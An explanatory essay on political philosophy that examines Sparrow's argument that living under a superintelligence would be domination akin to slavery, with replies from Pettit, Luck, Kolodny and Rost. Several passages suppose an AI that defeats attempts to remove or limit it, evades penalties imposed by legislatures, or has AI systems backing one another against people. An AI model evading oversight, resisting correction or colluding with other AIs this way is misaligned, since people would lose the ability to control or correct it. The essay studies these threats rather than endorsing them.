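People living under a superintelligence would therefore not be free. Sparrow compares their position to slavery and concludes that anyone who expects AI research to lead to superintelligence has a strong reason to want that research stopped.

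He takes the third premise from people who worry about friendliness. They generally assume that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If they are wrong, his argument fails, but friendliness also matters much less, because people could switch off an unfriendly AI.

### What domination means

The first two premises come from Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of "republican" freedom, an idea that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who had a master, or *dominus*. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit recalls their image of a slave with a kindly master. Such a slave might do as he liked all day, but only because his master let him.

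Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will. Interfering in a choice means removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving or manipulating the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Suppose an employer could fire workers for talking politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The employer hasn't interfered, but the workers are still speaking by permission.

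Pettit is mainly concerned with power over the choices that matter most for living well in a society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He doesn't ask for complete protection even for these choices. People have enough protection if they pass what he calls the "eyeball test", which means they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A rich person and a poor one can both pass if laws and social pressure keep the rich one from pushing the poor one around.

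Power also stops being domination when the people under it can control it. In a 1997 book that Sparrow quotes, Pettit wrote that interference need not be arbitrary if people can effectively contest it. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but a government doesn't dominate taxpayers if it has to defend the tax in public and can lose office over it. Sparrow stresses that citizens must be able to stop a government that listens to their objections but fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

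He expects humans to fail the eyeball test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react.

Sparrow treats people's feelings as a fairly good guide to whether someone dominates them. Pettit separates feelings from domination more sharply, since a person can be in another's power without knowing it. People whom an AI had charmed, or bred to be trusting, might feel no fear. They would still fail the test, because passing it requires having no good reason to be afraid.

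### The owner who leaves the door open

Suppose an owner always leaves the garden door open. The dog goes out whenever it likes, though the owner could close the door at any moment.

On the view that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, freedom is the absence of interference. Nobody stops the dog from going out, so it is free to go out. On the republican view it isn't, because it can go out only while the owner is willing. Pettit's theory is about people, and a dog can't contest anything, so the comparison is clearer with an adult human in the dog's place and an AI that controls the front door:

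| What the AI does | Negative liberty | Republican freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open but could lock it at will | Free to go out | Unfree |
| Locks the door whenever it likes | Unfree while the door is locked | Unfree |
| Locks the door only in an epidemic, under a rule that residents can contest and repeal | Unfree while the door is locked | Free |

*Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for applying the republican idea of freedom to AI, says that this freedom requires both more and less than an absence of interference.

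Defenders of negative liberty reply that they can also explain what is wrong with having a kind master. Suppose a slave's owner leaves him alone only because he flatters her. He can do as he likes or stop flattering her, but not both, because she would then interfere. He is already unfree in the negative sense. Some defenders add that people are less free the more likely interference is. An AI with a 1% chance each year of locking the door for good would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years, which is a serious threat to freedom on either view.

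The two views disagree most when interference is very unlikely. Pettit thinks a person in someone else's power can complain both about the likelihood of interference and about being in that power at all. The first complaint weakens as interference becomes less likely, but the second remains. Readers who are unpersuaded by the second complaint will think a perfectly reliable keeper takes away little or no freedom. They would still need grounds for believing the keeper was reliable, and no test can yet provide them.

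The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks instead that people object to slavery and caste mainly because they involve ranking beneath another person. Pettit tests this on Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband, Torvald, has power over her under the law and customs of the time. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and even regretted his power, Nora's problem would be solved on Kolodny's account but not on Pettit's. Kolodny also holds that only a natural person can subordinate someone in this way, so an AI couldn't. Anyone who finds the life of a human pet degrading will probably think this definition is too narrow.

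### An AI that obeys, or that cannot want to harm people

One objection to Sparrow is that people could make the decisions and leave the AI to carry them out, as a legislature does with a civil service. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But an AI strong enough to defeat any attempt to remove it serves people only as long as it wants to.

Even if an AI had to obey, it would matter whose orders it followed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, and fully aligned with human goals, would give unparalleled power to the people who controlled it, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. Those people would then dominate everyone else. To avoid this, humanity would need a way to share control of the AI, as well as an AI that obeyed.

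Another proposal is to build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow answers that this would not make people free if the AI could still act against them should its wishes change. Their freedom would be safe only if the AI's design made such wishes impossible. He doubts that people could limit a superintelligence in this way, and he questions whether a machine with hardwired desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing the AI's motives would also be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might be mistaken.

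In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024) points out that someone can be unable to want something and still be an agent. Most people couldn't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents.

Sparrow's test may also seem to make everyone unfree already. Kolodny argues that your fellow citizens could overpower you if they all ganged up on you, so on Pettit's definition they dominate you now. Pettit replies that a hostile group might form, but until one does, there is no agent that can interfere. This reply wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which would be a single agent that knew what it could do. It might not apply to many separate AI systems either. In Pettit's example, the hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back them up, and AI systems could be equally sure of one another's support.

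The reply might work for an AI whose design really ruled out harmful wishes. People would then have to fear only an altered version or a successor, which might never exist. But anyone able to alter the design at will would have power over everybody else, so even the developers would have to be unable to change it, and any mistake in it would be permanent.

### Children, patients and dogs with rights

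Many people depend on someone else's goodwill without being slaves. A surgeon could do almost anything to a patient under anaesthetic, and parents have great power over a small child. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents do dominate their children and that this is acceptable. Removing their power to act against a child's interests would require supervising families so closely that children would lose the intimacy and care they need. She concludes that parents should raise children with as little domination as possible.

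These cases differ from a superintelligence's power over humanity in two ways. The dependence usually ends, because patients wake up and children grow up. Outsiders can also intervene, as when a hospital suspends a surgeon or a court removes a child from cruel parents. If one AI controlled everything, no outsider could intervene for humanity.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that dogs and other domesticated animals should be citizens of the communities they live in. Dogs would have a right to remain there, and the community would have to count their interests as part of the public good. They would also have a say, through people who knew them well enough to interpret what they wanted. Donaldson and Kymlicka base this model on people with severe intellectual disabilities, some of whom depend on others all their lives but still have rights that their carers must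 respect. Some animal rights theorists would rather let domesticated animals die out, because they think such dependence is wrong in itself. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that everyone is dependent at some stage of life, and that the wrong lies in how others treat those who depend on them.

Sparrow writes that to be a pet is to be enslaved. That fairly describes the legal position of most dogs, which are property. But if a dog had an independent advocate who could take its owner to court for shutting the garden door, the owner could no longer shut it at will. So a weak and dependent animal can live with someone much stronger without being in that person's power.

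But the advocate, the judge and the legislators would all be human. If people as a whole decided to abolish dogs' citizenship, the dogs could do nothing about it. *Zoopolis* shows how to free a dog from its owner's domination but not from humanity's. AI systems could similarly give humans rights against any single AI, and acting together they could still withdraw those rights. Humans would be better placed than dogs because they could read the laws, speak for themselves and notice a betrayal, but these abilities would protect them only if the AI systems had to listen to them.

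### What people might gain in return

A reader could accept everything Sparrow says about freedom and still think it worth giving up if an AI cured most diseases and ended poverty in return. Sparrow admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that the prospect is a threat and not a promise, and that the benefits would have to be spectacular.

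Luck uses air travel to explain why it matters whether the best case is good. People board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If even the best flight ended in a hijacking, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds of a crash. This assumes that staying at home, which stands for forgoing advanced AI, is no worse than being hijacked. Someone dying of a disease that AI could cure might disagree.

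Rule by an AI could also make people freer in some ways. Pettit wants states to provide welfare partly because poverty forces people to accept terms that put them in someone else's power. An AI that guaranteed everyone a good income would free many people from bad employers, and some from controlling spouses. But people couldn't leave a superintelligence that ran the whole planet, as they can sometimes leave an employer or a spouse.

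Luck goes further and argues that people shouldn't want as much freedom as possible. In one imagined future, luxury corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can do so stops it. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates people. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have under a power that overrules them only when that is right. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* gives a milder example, in which AI might take away people's freedom to discriminate in favour of their own tribe, and says this would not be much of a loss.

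Luck also applies Sparrow's argument to God, who could interfere in human choices even more easily than an AI could. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope so, for roughly this reason, but those who would welcome a perfectly good God have to reject one of its premises.

Both the alien example and the comparison with God assume a ruler that is right about when to interfere. People living under a real AI would have to judge whether it was right, and could do nothing if they decided it wasn't. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call the idea of being rightly dominated highly problematic even if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they don't.

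### Whether institutions could bind an AI

States are already far stronger than any citizen. Republicans don't think this alone makes every citizen a slave, because elections, courts and public protest can keep the state under control. People might hope to control a superintelligence in the same way.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a favourable version of this idea, in which a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job has authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and it lapses unless they regularly renew it.

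Rost compares this with the way legislatures control central banks. Legislators can read the bank's published reasoning, question its leaders and eventually replace them. If the reasoning is obscure, the other two checks may still work. But all three depend on legislators being able to judge how well the bank is doing. Legislators who couldn't judge a superintelligence's work would lose all three checks at once, and the superintelligence might also be able to evade any penalty they imposed. They would still have the legal power to overrule it, but they couldn't use that power in practice.

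Rost concludes that better institutions alone won't solve the problem, because Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This conclusion may be too pessimistic about simple choices. People can notice that an AI has locked the door, and vote to open it, without understanding how the AI reasons. But they would still need a way to make it comply. Governments usually give way partly because they depend on people's work and taxes, and an AI that could run everything with machines would not depend on either.

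Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need several AI systems that could restrain one another. They might supply the missing force if enough of them sided with people.

People might also give up control without any AI taking it. Rost describes legislatures that see how well an AI handles one area and then hand it another, with a proper vote each time. The legislatures could refuse to renew its authority at the next vote, but only if people could still manage without it.
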